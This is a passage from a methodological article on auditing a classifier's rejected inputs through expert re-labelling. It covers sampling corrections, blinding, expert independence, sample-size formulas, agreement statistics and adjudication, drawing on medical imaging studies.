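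| | Changed, rejected | Changed, accepted | Share of changed labels that are on rejected scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 24 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 73% |
| Scaled up to 1,000 scans | 80 of 200 | 120 of 800 | 40% |

The two label-change rates, 40% and 15%, need no correction, but the last column does. The auditor sampled nearly a third of the rejected scans but fewer than one in 13 of the accepted ones, so each accepted scan in the sample represents more scans than each rejected one does. Without a correction for this, the classifier appears to reject 73% of the scans where experts disagree with the label, when it rejects only 40% of them. If the audit had included no accepted scans, the uncorrected share would have been 100%.

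*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes an early correction by Begg and Greenes that works in a similar way. It takes the rate of disease among verified patients with each test result and applies it to the unverified patients with the same result. These rates are sound if the researchers chose whom to verify by test result alone, but they can be wrong if the choice also depended on something else about the patient. An auditor who picks the most puzzling of the rejected scans therefore makes even the 40% unreliable, and no later weighting can correct it unless the auditor recorded what made a scan puzzling.

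The accepted scans in the control arm need to cover the whole range of confidence. The FDA describes how studies make a test look better than it is when they recruit very healthy and very sick patients but leave out the intermediate ones, who are harder to diagnose. An auditor who compares rejected inputs only with those accepted at 99% confidence makes the same mistake. Sampling at several confidence levels also shows whether the label-change rate climbs steadily towards the threshold or jumps there. A steady climb would mean that inputs just above the threshold are almost as hard as those just below it.

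The FDA also says that researchers estimating a test's accuracy must re-test at least some of the cases where the two earlier results agreed, using the best available way of establishing the truth. An expert's opinion of an image often falls short of that standard. When it does, the audit measures how often experts disagree with the original labels rather than how often those labels are wrong.

### Balance the classes

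Rejected and accepted inputs often contain different proportions of each class, which can produce a difference in label changes by itself. Suppose experts change 30% of "abnormal" labels and 5% of "normal" ones, whether or not the classifier rejected the scan. If 80% of the rejected scans and 20% of the accepted scans are abnormal, the label-change rates are

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25% for rejected scans, and
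0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% for accepted scans.

The classifier appears to have picked out the hard scans when it has only picked out the abnormal ones. In the FDA's example, quadrupling the number of people without the condition lowers the new test's agreement with the older test's positive results from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither test has changed.

The auditor can match the groups by drawing accepted scans in the same class proportions as the rejected ones. Alternatively, the auditor can sample without matching, calculate the label-change rate for each class, and average those rates using the same class weights for both groups. Both methods should use the original labels to define the classes, since the classifier may have given no answer for the rejected inputs.

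Balancing the groups by class can also hide a real difference in difficulty. If abnormal scans are harder to read and the classifier rejects them for that reason, a hospital that receives the rejected scans will get harder ones. It makes sense to report both the unbalanced comparison, which describes that workload, and the balanced one, which shows whether the classifier picks out harder scans within a class. Matching on image quality is riskier. If blurred scans are hard to read, comparing blurred rejected scans only with blurred accepted ones removes much of the difference in difficulty that the audit was supposed to detect.

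### Mix the inputs and hide where they came from

An expert who sees the original label may accept it without much thought, which lowers the label-change rate in both groups. Seeing the classifier's answer can bias the expert towards it. Seeing its confidence score also reveals which inputs the classifier rejected, which gives the expert a reason to look for something difficult in them.

This last expectation can create a difference between the groups by itself. Suppose the experts would change 15% of the labels in both groups if they knew nothing about the selection, but 25% when they believe that a computer found the scan difficult. An audit that reveals the selection will tend to find 25% in one group and 15% in the other, even if the groups don't really differ. A larger audit is more likely to find this false difference statistically significant. With 250 scans in each group, it would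 do so about four times in five. The FDA gives the general rule that adding subjects to a study does not reduce bias.

Warning an expert that a scan is difficult could also make it look easier, because the expert might read it more slowly and get it right. The auditor cannot correct for an effect whose direction is unknown, and so has to prevent it.

Even with the labels hidden, file names, folders, dates and differences in cropping can reveal whether the classifier rejected an input. Someone other than the experts should therefore rename every input, put them all in the same format, and shuffle the two groups into one random order. Shuffling also prevents fatigue from affecting one group more than the other, as it would if the experts read all the rejected inputs at the end of the day.

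The mix of rejected and accepted scans can also affect what experts expect. If the classifier usually rejects one scan in five, a batch with 60 rejected scans and 60 accepted ones is harder than normal work, and experts who notice may start to doubt the easy scans as well. Adding 180 more accepted scans would restore the usual proportion. The auditor will leave most of the added scans out of the comparison, but the experts need not know this.

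Kızıltoprak and colleagues took several precautions of this sort. Their two specialists could not see the chatbots' answers, and the researchers who prepared the case summaries and ran the sessions did not know the specialists' conclusions. The two specialists could not agree on seven cases, so a third specialist reviewed and decided those seven. The third specialist did not see the chatbots' answers either, but had joined the study to resolve disputes and could reasonably have expected every case to be difficult. Adding some undisputed cases to the seven would have made that harder to assume.

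An auditor can measure the effect of expectation with a small experiment. Two randomly chosen groups of experts read the same accepted scans, but one group receives them under the heading "difficult cases". Any systematic difference between the two groups' answers comes from the heading.

### Choose experts who did not make the original labels

If an expert re-checks his own labels, a mistake he makes every time will never appear as a changed label, and he has a stake in the result. In *Inter-rater reliability of functional MRI data quality control assessments*, a study of how four researchers judged the quality of brain scans, Williams, Hedger and colleagues (2023) suggest that people may overlook faults in data they collected themselves, because discarding it would waste the time and money they spent. They did not test this, but someone who spent months producing labels could plausibly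 be reluctant to find fault with them too.

The new experts' methods also need to be independent of the first experts' methods. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* describes four studies that re-tested disagreements between a DNA-based panel and conventional methods. All four used further DNA-based tests, which one would expect to agree with the panel. They generally did when the panel was positive and the conventional method negative, but in the opposite case they more often agreed with the conventional method. Similarly, experts from one department who all learned the same rule for a borderline liver will confirm each other's labels, even though a doctor trained elsewhere might change them.

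The experts should agree on what each label means before they start labelling, since otherwise some changed labels will reflect only different definitions. Williams and colleagues gave their raters written criteria and held a training session with three example scans. But one of the raters, who had helped develop the software for judging the scans, chose those examples, and this sort of training can pass on one person's habits along with the definitions. It would be better if someone who will not be labelling chose the training examples from outside the audit.

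### Give the experts the same information

The original labellers may have had much more information than the image. A doctor who examined the patient, read the medical history or saw an earlier scan can correctly label an image that is ambiguous on its own. If the new experts receive only the image, some labels will change because the experts lack this information. This probably contributed to the American radiologist's many disagreements in the Chilean liver study.

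Kızıltoprak and colleagues had the same difficulty with their seven disputed cases. The first two specialists worked from complete dental charts and X-rays, but privacy rules limited the third to the written summaries that the chatbots received. The researchers acknowledged this weakness and repeated their analysis without those seven cases.

Ideally, experts label each case twice, first seeing only what the classifier received and then seeing everything the original labellers had. The second label is the one to compare with the original label. If the two expert labels often differ, the classifier's input was missing something that mattered. The labelling has to happen in this order because an expert can't forget a patient's history after reading it.

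### Show some inputs again

Experts contradict themselves, so some labels would change even if the original labeller read everything again. To measure this, the auditor includes a random sample from both groups a second time, under new names and without telling the experts. The Chilean study used hidden duplicates this way.

The interval between an expert's two labellings of an input has to be long enough for the expert to forget it. Kızıltoprak and colleagues left at least 48 hours between repeated sessions with each chatbot and switched off its memory. People need longer, and the two radiologists in the fatty-liver study by Cengiz and colleagues waited a month. Striking images may need more time, or the auditor can leave them out of the repeated set, provided the same exclusion rule applies to both groups.

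Having an expert label the same input twice does not show whether the labels are right. Suppose two experts each misread one lump in ten. The first makes random slips and so misreads the same lump twice in only 1% of cases. The second always misreads one type of lump, which makes up a tenth of the total, and so misreads the same lump twice in 10% of cases. The second expert looks perfectly consistent, and only a comparison with other experts or with outside evidence such as a biopsy can expose the error.

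### Should experts be able to answer "cannot tell"?

Forcing experts to choose a class for every input hides their doubt. Radiologists may unanimously call a borderline lump "benign" while all knowing that they are only choosing the likelier class. Given a "cannot tell" option, some would presumably use it, and the audit would collect evidence about whether the input contains enough information to determine the label.

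Experts may not agree about when to use an "uncertain" label. Williams and colleagues asked four raters to sort 129 people's brain scans into "include", "exclude" and "uncertain", where "uncertain" meant a marginal scan with some problems. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.731 for "exclude" and 0.514 for "include", but only 0.013 for "uncertain".

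Each rater judged 104 people's scans. One rater called three of them uncertain, and another called 12 uncertain. At least one rater chose "uncertain" for 27 people, but for 21 of those, only one rater did. A lone "uncertain" usually reflected the rater more than the scan, since in 20 of those 21 cases all the other raters gave the same answer, either "include" or "exclude".

The raters unanimously chose "uncertain" for only one person's scans, which had been an example in the training session. They unanimously excluded two similar sets of scans, even though the largest movement in each was smaller. The raters may have remembered the verdict on the example without learning a rule they could apply to other scans.

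This is one study with written quality criteria, and its middle category for marginal scans differs slightly from "cannot tell". One of the six pairs of raters also agreed on "uncertain" more often than expected by chance. Even so, an auditor should not treat one expert's "cannot tell" as proof that an input is ambiguous.

Leaving out the uncertain answers removes the evidence the audit was set up to find. Williams and colleagues report that doing so raised an overall measure of agreement from 0.508 to 0.694. The FDA warns that discarding inconclusive results is likely to bias the estimates. As one option, it suggests calculating everything twice, counting the inconclusive results first as positive and then as negative.

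The auditor calculates the label-change rate twice, counting "cannot tell" first as a changed label and then as an unchanged one. Suppose the experts change the labels on 20 of 60 rejected scans and cannot decide on another 10, while for 60 accepted scans they change 8 and cannot decide on 2. The label-change rate is then between 33% and 50% for rejected scans and between 13% and 17% for accepted ones. These ranges do not overlap, so the rate is higher for rejected scans however the auditor counts the undecided ones.

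A better form has two questions. The expert must first choose the most likely class, then mark any other class that a competent colleague could defend. The forced choice ensures that the label-change rate covers every input, and the second question records doubt without letting a cautious expert avoid answering. Geist and Wilkinson proposed something similar for handwritten digits. Experts will still differ in how readily they mark a second class, so the auditor needs several experts to answer this question too.

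### How many inputs?

The number depends on the smallest difference that the auditor wants to be able to detect. Let p₁ be the label-change rate for rejected inputs, p₂ the rate for accepted inputs, and p̄ the average of the two. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, a standard formula gives the number of inputs in each group:

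n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.15, the two terms in the brackets are 1.24 and 0.51. The square of their sum is about 3.06, and dividing by 0.25² gives 49 inputs per group. Fisher's exact test requires about 57 per group.

| Change rate, rejected | Change rate, accepted | Inputs per group | With Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
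| 40% | 5% | 22 | 27 |
| 40% | 15% | 49 | 57 |
| 40% | 20% | 82 | 91 |
| 30% | 15% | 121 | 134 |
| 25% | 15% | 250 | 270 |

The required sample size depends heavily on the rate for accepted inputs. In the liver ultrasound studies, readers changed their own answers on about one scan in five, so the third row is a more realistic plan for that field than the second. An auditor who doesn't know the rate can re-label a few dozen accepted inputs first and choose the sample size from the result.

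Rejected inputs may be scarce. The liver classifier rejected 7 of 114 regions in its first test, and at that rate it would need about 800 regions to produce 49 rejections. Extra accepted inputs can make up for part of the shortage. To detect a difference between rates of 40% and 15%, about 31 rejected and 93 accepted inputs give the same power as 49 of each.

These figures assume that the inputs are independent. The auditor should take only one image from each patient or use an analysis that accounts for correlation between images of the same patient. Showing 49 inputs to three experts produces 147 answers, but the sample size is still 49.

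Eighty per cent power is also a modest goal. If experts change 40% of the labels on 49 rejected inputs and 15% on 49 accepted ones, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 8 to 42 points. That is enough to show that experts change more labels on the rejected inputs, but too wide to show how many more. An auditor who wants to estimate the size of the gap should choose the sample size to give an interval of a chosen width. Kızıltoprak and colleagues did this for their agreement scores and arrived at a minimum of 60 patients.

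### Why can't more inputs replace more experts?

A large sample re-labelled by one expert shows precisely how often that expert disagrees with the original labels, but hospitals want to know about experts in general, and experts differ. One radiologist might contradict the labels on rejected scans far more often than on accepted ones, while another contradicts both equally often.

Suppose that the gap between the two label-change rates averages 25 points, with 40% for rejected and 15% for accepted, but that it varies between experts with a standard deviation of 10 points. If R experts each read n different inputs from each group, the variance of the estimated average gap is about

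0.10²/R + (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.85)/(R · n).

More inputs reduce only the second term. The first shrinks only with more experts.

| Experts | Inputs per group for each expert | Total per group | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | ±21 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | ±20 points |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | ±13 points |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | ±10 points |

Having one expert read ten times as many inputs barely reduces the margin, but dividing the original number among four experts reduces it by more than a third. The standard deviation of 10 points is invented, and an audit with a single expert could not estimate the real one. Such an audit would typically report the much narrower margin from the second term alone, about ±8 points for 200 inputs per group, and so greatly overstate its precision.

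If every expert labels different inputs, the auditor can't tell whether two experts disagree about the same one. A partly overlapping design avoids this. Williams and colleagues gave each of their four raters scans from 104 of the 129 people, so that at least three raters judged each person's scans. The totals imply that all four judged the scans of 29 people. An audit with more experts could use less overlap, as long as at least two experts read each input and the auditor balances the assignments between rejected and accepted inputs.

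### Write down the analysis first

The same expert answers can produce very different label-change rates, depending on how the auditor counts a change. Suppose three experts read every input, and each independently disagrees with the original label 15% of the time. The label-change rate is 6% if at least two experts must disagree for a label to count as changed, 15% if the auditor averages over the experts, and 39% if one expert's disagreement is enough. An auditor who chooses the counting rule after seeing the results can therefore choose whether to report a high rate or a low one.

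A written plan therefore has to define what counts as a change before the experts begin. It should also fix the threshold, the sampling rates, the class weights, the treatment of "cannot tell", the main statistical test and the rule for leaving out unreadable inputs. Kızıltoprak and colleagues set their statistical plan and their procedure for resolving disputes between experts before locking the dataset. They decided in advance, for instance, that an answer without a usable classification would count against the chatbot.

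Settling disputes by discussion can bring back the problem of re-testing only selected cases. In the gum-disease study, the specialists discussed only the 12 patients they had classified differently and accepted the other 93 classifications. The chatbots' answers played no part in choosing the 12, so this did not favour the chatbots in the way that discrepant analysis favours a new test. But any mistake that both specialists had made remained in the reference labels. An auditor can add a random sample of undisputed inputs to the discussion. The auditor should also keep each expert's first answer, because the discussion removes the disagreements that the audit is meant to count.

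The audit report should account for every input, including those the experts could not read, and give results as fractions as well as percentages, as the FDA recommends. A fraction such as "three of seven" shows how few inputs a figure of 43% is based on.

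## When an expert changes a label, was the input ambiguous or the first label wrong?

In the liver audit, a radiologist changed three labels out of seven, and Hamid and colleagues concluded that the scans were hard to read. But a changed label only shows that two answers differ, which can happen for at least four reasons:

- The input is ambiguous, and the two readers chose different defensible labels.
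- The original label is an error that competent experts would recognise on a careful reading.
- The re-reader made a slip. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) gives momentary inattention and fatigue as typical causes.
- The readers had different information, such as the patient's history, or different standards, such as where "mild" ends and "moderate" begins.

Of these explanations, only ambiguity supports the claim that the input doesn't settle which label is correct. Label errors and slips can occur on inputs that experts find easy.

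### Why isn't one re-reader enough?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a form of measurement. They write the label that person i gives to input j on occasion t as

Y(i, j, t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t).

Here μ is the true label, β is error due to the difficulty of the input, ρ is the person's lasting tendencies and σ is the noise of the occasion. They illustrate ρ with someone who lacks medical knowledge and twice labels a true claim about vitamin D "false", and σ with someone who labels "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on one occasion and false on another. A separate term for label errors is unnecessary, because the original labels came from people with the same weaknesses.

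A single reading by one expert gives only the sum of these terms. An auditor needs readings from other experts to estimate ρ, and a repeat reading by the same expert to estimate σ. Even many readings by many experts can't separate μ from β, since both belong to the input. Separating them takes outside evidence, such as a biopsy.

Suppose an expert re-labels 100 rejected scans, each either normal or abnormal, and changes 40 labels. The table shows the results further readings would give if all 40 changes had the same cause.

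| Cause of the 40 changes | Scans on which a second expert gives the first expert's answer | Scans on which the first expert repeats the answer months later |
|---|---|---|
| 40 original labels are plainly wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Every scan is ambiguous, and 40% of experts would reject its label | 52 | 52 to 100 |
| The first expert slips at random on 40% of readings | 60 | 52 |
| The first expert uses an unusual definition | 60 | 100 |

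The range in the second row depends on whether experts judge an ambiguous scan afresh each time or by habit. Real label changes will have a mixture of causes, and no competent expert mislabels 40% of clear scans. But if only the first expert relabelled the scans, every row would show 40 changed labels.

Original labels often come from very few people too. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to test products that analyse images of the eye. One person labelled 29 of them, two people labelled 43, and three or more labelled 41. The developers of the other 54 did not specify a number. Some developers who used a single labeller asked for another opinion only where the product disagreed with that person, which is the mistake behind discrepant analysis.

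### What would five experts show?

Suppose five new experts label a scan without seeing the original label. If all five choose the other label, the original is probably an error. If experts were evenly divided on the scan, all five would choose the other label only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But if 80% of experts favour the other label, the chance is 33% (0.8⁵), so even when all five agree, a minority of experts may have good reason to choose the original.

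A 3–2 split among five experts suggests that a scan is ambiguous, but slips can also cause one. If each expert independently slips on one clear scan in ten, the five will split 3–2 on about 8% of clear scans. On evenly balanced scans, where each vote is like a coin toss, the figure is 63%. A second round of readings helps to distinguish slips from ambiguity, because slips seldom recur. Only about 0.7% of clear scans would split 3–2 in both rounds, compared with 39% of balanced ones. The 39% would be higher if experts tended to repeat their own answers.

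A persistent split can also come from different standards. The auditor can check this by comparing how each expert votes across many scans. If the same two experts nearly always vote "abnormal" when the panel splits, they probably use a lower threshold than their colleagues. If the experts who vote "abnormal" change from scan to scan, ambiguity is more likely. The auditor can then give all five experts the same definition and the same patient records. Splits that disappear came from differences in standards or information.

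Patterns of disagreement over time can also help distinguish ambiguous inputs from wrong labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines sentiment labels for political text in Setswana, a southern African language. Labellers confused "negative" and "neutral" more often than any other pair in every batch, with 1,448 cases in all. The paper attributes this confusion to indirect criticism that resembles factual statement. In batches five to seven, agreement fell because confusion increased between all pairs of labels. The paper attributes that decline to people labelling without much thought and working at different times, which is plausible because the language is unlikely to have become more ambiguous in every respect at once. The steady confusion between "negative" and "neutral" is weaker evidence of ambiguity, because two labellers with different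 definitions of "neutral" would also produce it.

### Measuring change and disagreement

*Pairwise disagreement* compares the new answers with each other, while the label-change rate compares them with the original label. If p is the share of experts who choose a given class, pairwise disagreement for one input is 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over the classes. This is the chance that two answers drawn at random from those shares will differ.

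| Answers from five experts | Label-change rate | Pairwise disagreement | Pairs of experts who differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All keep the original label | 0% | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| One rejects it | 20% | 0.32 | 4 of 10 |
| Three reject it | 60% | 0.48 | 6 of 10 |
| All choose the same other label | 100% | 0 | 0 of 10 |

(The formula gives 0.48 where six pairs in ten differ because it allows the same expert's answer to come up twice. Multiplying by n/(n − 1), or 1.25 for five experts, corrects this.)

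The bottom row shows the typical pattern for a label error, where the label-change rate is high and the new experts all agree. An auditor who reports only the label-change rate can't distinguish a few wrong labels from many split votes.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two experts would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa therefore depends on how common each class is. In both columns of the table, two experts agree on 94% of 1,000 scans.

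| | Each calls 50% positive | Each calls 5% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Both say positive | 470 | 20 |
| Only one says positive | 60 | 60 |
| Both say negative | 470 | 920 |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The low kappa in the right-hand column reflects real disagreement. Of the 80 scans that at least one expert called positive, the experts agreed on only 20. Kappa is useful for measuring how well experts agree about which scans are positive.

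Kappa can mislead when an auditor compares two groups with different proportions of positives. Suppose a classifier accepted the scans in the right-hand column. On the scans it rejected, the same experts each call half positive and agree on 80%. Kappa is then 0.60 for the rejected scans and 0.37 for the accepted ones, so the rejected scans look easier, even though the experts disagree on 20% of them and on only 6% of the accepted ones.

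In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (2026), Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues had pairs of oncologists independently answer questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. On the most complex questions about patients in Munich, the pairs agreed 61.4% of the time and kappa was 0.57. On the simplest questions about patients in an intensive-care database, they agreed 75% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. Moll and colleagues explain that 72.5% of the answers to the latter questions were "false", which raised the agreement expected by chance.

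Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two classes, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of positives. For K classes, it is the sum of π(1 − π) over the classes, divided by K − 1. AC1 is less likely to drop sharply when one class is rare. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, three specialists all agreed on 97.5% of mouth images, and 91% of those images showed no lesion. AC1 was 0.981, and Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.921.

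AC1 has the opposite drawback. It rises as positives become rarer, even if the experts don't agree more often, and it can be high when the experts rarely agree on which scans are positive. Raw pairwise disagreement is easier to interpret when comparing rejected and accepted inputs, provided the auditor also reports it separately for each class.

### How often do experts contradict themselves?

Wong, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies*, had five experts label 20,099 images of brain tissue for three kinds of amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Six months later, the experts saw some of the images again, three times each and mixed in with new ones. The researchers rotated some of these repeats. The experts agreed with themselves on 93% of images for cored plaques, 92% for diffuse plaques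 and 98% for amyloid in blood vessels.

The experts agreed with each other much less. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.50 for cored plaques, 0.46 for diffuse plaques and 0.76 for blood vessels. Of the images that at least one expert marked as containing a cored plaque, only 11% were marked by all five, and 44% were marked by only one expert.

The 93% self-agreement is not adjusted for chance, but the kappa of 0.50 between experts is, so comparing the two can't show that nearly all the disagreement comes from lasting differences between experts. Wong and colleagues put the share of cored plaques in the first round at 12%. If two experts each marked that share, a kappa of 0.50 would mean they agreed on about 89% of the images. The self-agreement figures also combine one reading from the first round with three from the second, so they partly measure consistency within a round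 rather than over six months. However, Wong and colleagues chose repeat images with many of the rarer kinds of amyloid, so the experts could not score well just by leaving those boxes unticked.

The experts' consistency still suggests that many of the lone votes for cored plaques were not slips. Either the experts had different standards, or each had a habitual way of labelling ambiguous images. But two undergraduates without formal training in neuropathology repeated their own answers almost as often as the experts did, at 92%, 90% and 97%.

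In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people scored pictures, and some scored the same pictures again five months later. Their two sets of scores correlated at 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different people. The paper infers that some of the variation between people would remain even if the people were all identical.

Standards can also change between rounds. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but only at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores. They may have moved towards a shared standard. The choice of texts may also explain part of the result. Some had first-round scores more than 50 points apart, and extreme scores tend to include unusually large errors, which would lower the correlation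 between rounds even if neither person's standard had changed.

### What reasons do experts give?

Votes show that experts disagree, but someone usually has to look at the cases to explain why. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for diabetic damage on a five-step scale from "none" to "proliferative". Three retina specialists graded each photograph independently, then discussed the ones they disagreed on until they all agreed. Settling disputed labels by discussion, or by asking another expert, is called *adjudication*.

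Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs. Their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of 1,813 photographs, and a retina specialist gave a likely reason for each difference.

| Reason | Photographs | Consensus more severe | Consensus less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Artefact or real damage | 39 | 6 | 33 |
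| Haemorrhage or microaneurysm | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the damage | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or not | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The direction of the differences suggests their cause. Missed microaneurysms nearly always made the ophthalmologists' grade too mild, and mistaking a speck of dust for damage usually made it too severe. An expert can correct both mistakes by pointing to the spot. When the difference was over whether a mark was a haemorrhage or a microaneurysm, the consensus grade was about equally likely to be more or less severe than the ophthalmologists' grade, as one would expect from a close judgement. One specialist judged the reasons for the differences, and Krause and colleagues do not report whether a second would have agreed.

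Ambiguity accounted for even fewer of the disagreements in the myeloma study. The oncologists agreed on 326 of 500 questions. A senior haematologist settled another 143 and recorded what had gone wrong:

| Kind of disagreement | Questions |
|---|---|
| Equivalent answers in different words or formats | 56 |
| Mistake or omission with no clinical importance | 52 |
| Clinically important difference | 12 |
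| Ambiguous question or evidence | 10 |
| One oncologist gave no answer | 8 |
| Both correct, at different levels of detail | 5 |

In 61 of these 143 cases, the oncologists' answers were equivalent or differed only in detail. An auditor who counts every mismatch as a changed label would make the records look much harder than they are.

Only 7% of the disagreements came from ambiguity, but that figure leaves out 31 questions. Both oncologists declined to answer 29 of them, and the haematologist could not settle the other two. The oncologists were told to abstain when the records did not clearly support an answer, so these may have been some of the most ambiguous questions in the study. Counting all 31 as ambiguous would raise the share to 24% (41 of 174).

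The haematologist also saw both oncologists' answers and had drafted the questions, which could have influenced how he sorted the disagreements. Sorting is a kind of labelling, so people can disagree about it too. In the same study, he sorted 115 answers from an AI system that differed from the settled answers, and a second person repeated the task without seeing his categories. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67.

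Language-processing researchers have another way to separate labelling errors from *human label variation*, in which people give different but valid labels to the same item. *EVADE* (2025) describes its use in VariErr, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explain the labels they give, and in a second round, annotators judge whether each explanation supports its label. An auditor could similarly ask one expert to defend the original label and another to defend the changed one. If a third expert finds both explanations sound, the input is probably ambiguous. If nobody can defend the original label, that label is probably wrong.

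The balance between error and legitimate variation depends on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose the better of two AI responses. People disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements should count as pure error. Choosing between responses is a matter of taste, so it probably produces more legitimate disagreement than looking for microaneurysms does.

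### Does adjudication reveal the right label?

The retinal study gives good evidence that a majority label can be wrong. After discussion, the specialists' consensus differed from their initial majority on 113 photographs and was more severe on 97 of them. Of the 125 photographs they finally graded as mild, the majority had first seen no disease in 58, so if the consensus is right, a majority vote would have misgraded nearly half the mild cases.

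There is also some evidence that the consensus was closer to what the photographs show. When Krause and colleagues gave a classifier sharper images, its AUC for detecting at least mild disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus grades, but hardly improved against the majority grades. Sharper images should make tiny lesions easier to detect, so we would expect this difference if the discussion had uncovered lesions that the majority missed. But the researchers had used other consensus grades to tune their classifiers, which may have made the classifiers agree better with the consensus grades in the test.

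Other disagreements ended because the specialists changed the rules. They found that the standard definitions were unclear in some cases, such as whether a photograph of the central retina with many haemorrhages was moderate or severe. Agreeing on narrower definitions resolved many of these disputes. They had also used different rules for swelling in the central retina, counting fatty deposits as a warning sign within either one or two disc diameters of the centre. They settled on one disc diameter for this set of photographs, but another set in the same study uses two. In such cases, the agreed label depends on a convention, and another panel could reasonably have chosen a different one.

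Opponents of a single settled label think it hides this kind of disagreement. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Annotating Ambiguous Images*, argue that ambiguity is a property of the data and not merely an error. They recommend *soft labels*, which record the share of people who chose each class. A soft label preserves a 3–2 split, but it does so even when the split comes from slips or misunderstandings. If two of five experts overlook a fracture, the resulting soft label of 60% fracture makes a clear X-ray look ambiguous.

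Ordinary datasets often don't show how contested their labels are. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight pathologists agreed unanimously on 424 of 792 skin lesions, and five to seven agreed on another 296. For the remaining 72, no diagnosis had more than four votes, and the most experienced pathologist chose the label. *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage* reports 2–1 votes on 536 of 1,018 images. Someone given only the final labels could not tell these cases from the unanimous ones.

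A confident or senior expert can also persuade colleagues without having better evidence, and an adjudicator who sees the votes can just follow them. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, a senior expert saw three colleagues' answers before choosing the final label. His choice matched the majority in all 115 treated cases, including 45 with a 2–1 split. The majority may have been right every time, but according to the paper, this agreement is not independent validation.

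Adjudication is more convincing when an expert can point to evidence that others missed than when the panel has to choose where to draw a line. The best test would be to give the disputed inputs to a second panel that doesn't know the first panel's decisions. Krause and colleagues recommend comparing different adjudication groups but did not do so. If both panels settle on the same label, it is probably right, or at least not the result of one persuasive colleague. If each panel reaches a firm consensus on a different label, the input is probably ambiguous, or the panels have different standards. Panels should also be free to conclude that two labels are defensible.

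Removing one member from a panel is a weaker test. *CleanPatrick* (2025) compares the majority verdicts of three experts on 400 images with the verdicts when one expert is left out, and reports kappas of 0.87 to 0.95. The two sets of verdicts share most of their votes, so they were bound to be similar. Three new experts might agree with the original panel much less.

### Looking for clear errors first

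Expert time is expensive, so a hospital that wants to correct its labels should start with those that are most likely to be wrong and easiest to settle. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank inputs for this purpose by a score:

score = cross-entropy between the label and the classifier's probabilities − entropy of those probabilities.

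Cross-entropy is high when the classifier gives the existing label a low probability, which suggests the label is wrong. Entropy is high when the classifier spreads its probability over several classes, which suggests the input is ambiguous. The score is cross-entropy minus entropy. For two classes, if the likelier class has probability p, the score is p · ln(p/(1 − p)) when the existing label is the other class, and −(1 − p) · ln(p/(1 − p)) when it is the likelier class.

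| Probability of the likelier class | Score if the label is the other class | Score if the label is the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.80 | −0.15 |
| 0.80 | 1.11 | −0.28 |
| 0.55 | 0.11 | −0.09 |

A classifier with a threshold of 0.8 rejects only inputs with a p below 0.8, and these all score below 1.11. The inputs at the top of the list are therefore accepted ones, where the classifier confidently predicts a class other than the label.

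Bernhardt and colleagues tested the method in simulations on everyday pictures and chest X-rays. To get 90% of the labels right, selecting inputs with a standard classifier took about 2.5 times fewer new labels than random selection on the pictures, and 3 times fewer on the X-rays. In a harder test, they made 40% of the labels wrong and re-labelled the top-ranked 10% of the dataset. Between 87% and 98% of the selected labels had been wrong. Selecting inputs by model uncertainty corrected far fewer labels, because it favoured inputs near the boundary between classes.

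The simulations assume that the majority label is correct, which the retinal study gives reason to doubt. Subtracting entropy also made little difference on the X-rays. And if a classifier has learned a consistent mistake from its training labels, its answer will match the wrong label, so the input will get a low score.

In *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling* (Gitau, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), haematologists reviewed all 1,789 white blood cell images on which a classifier's answer differed from the label, and a sample of 1,954 on which the two matched.

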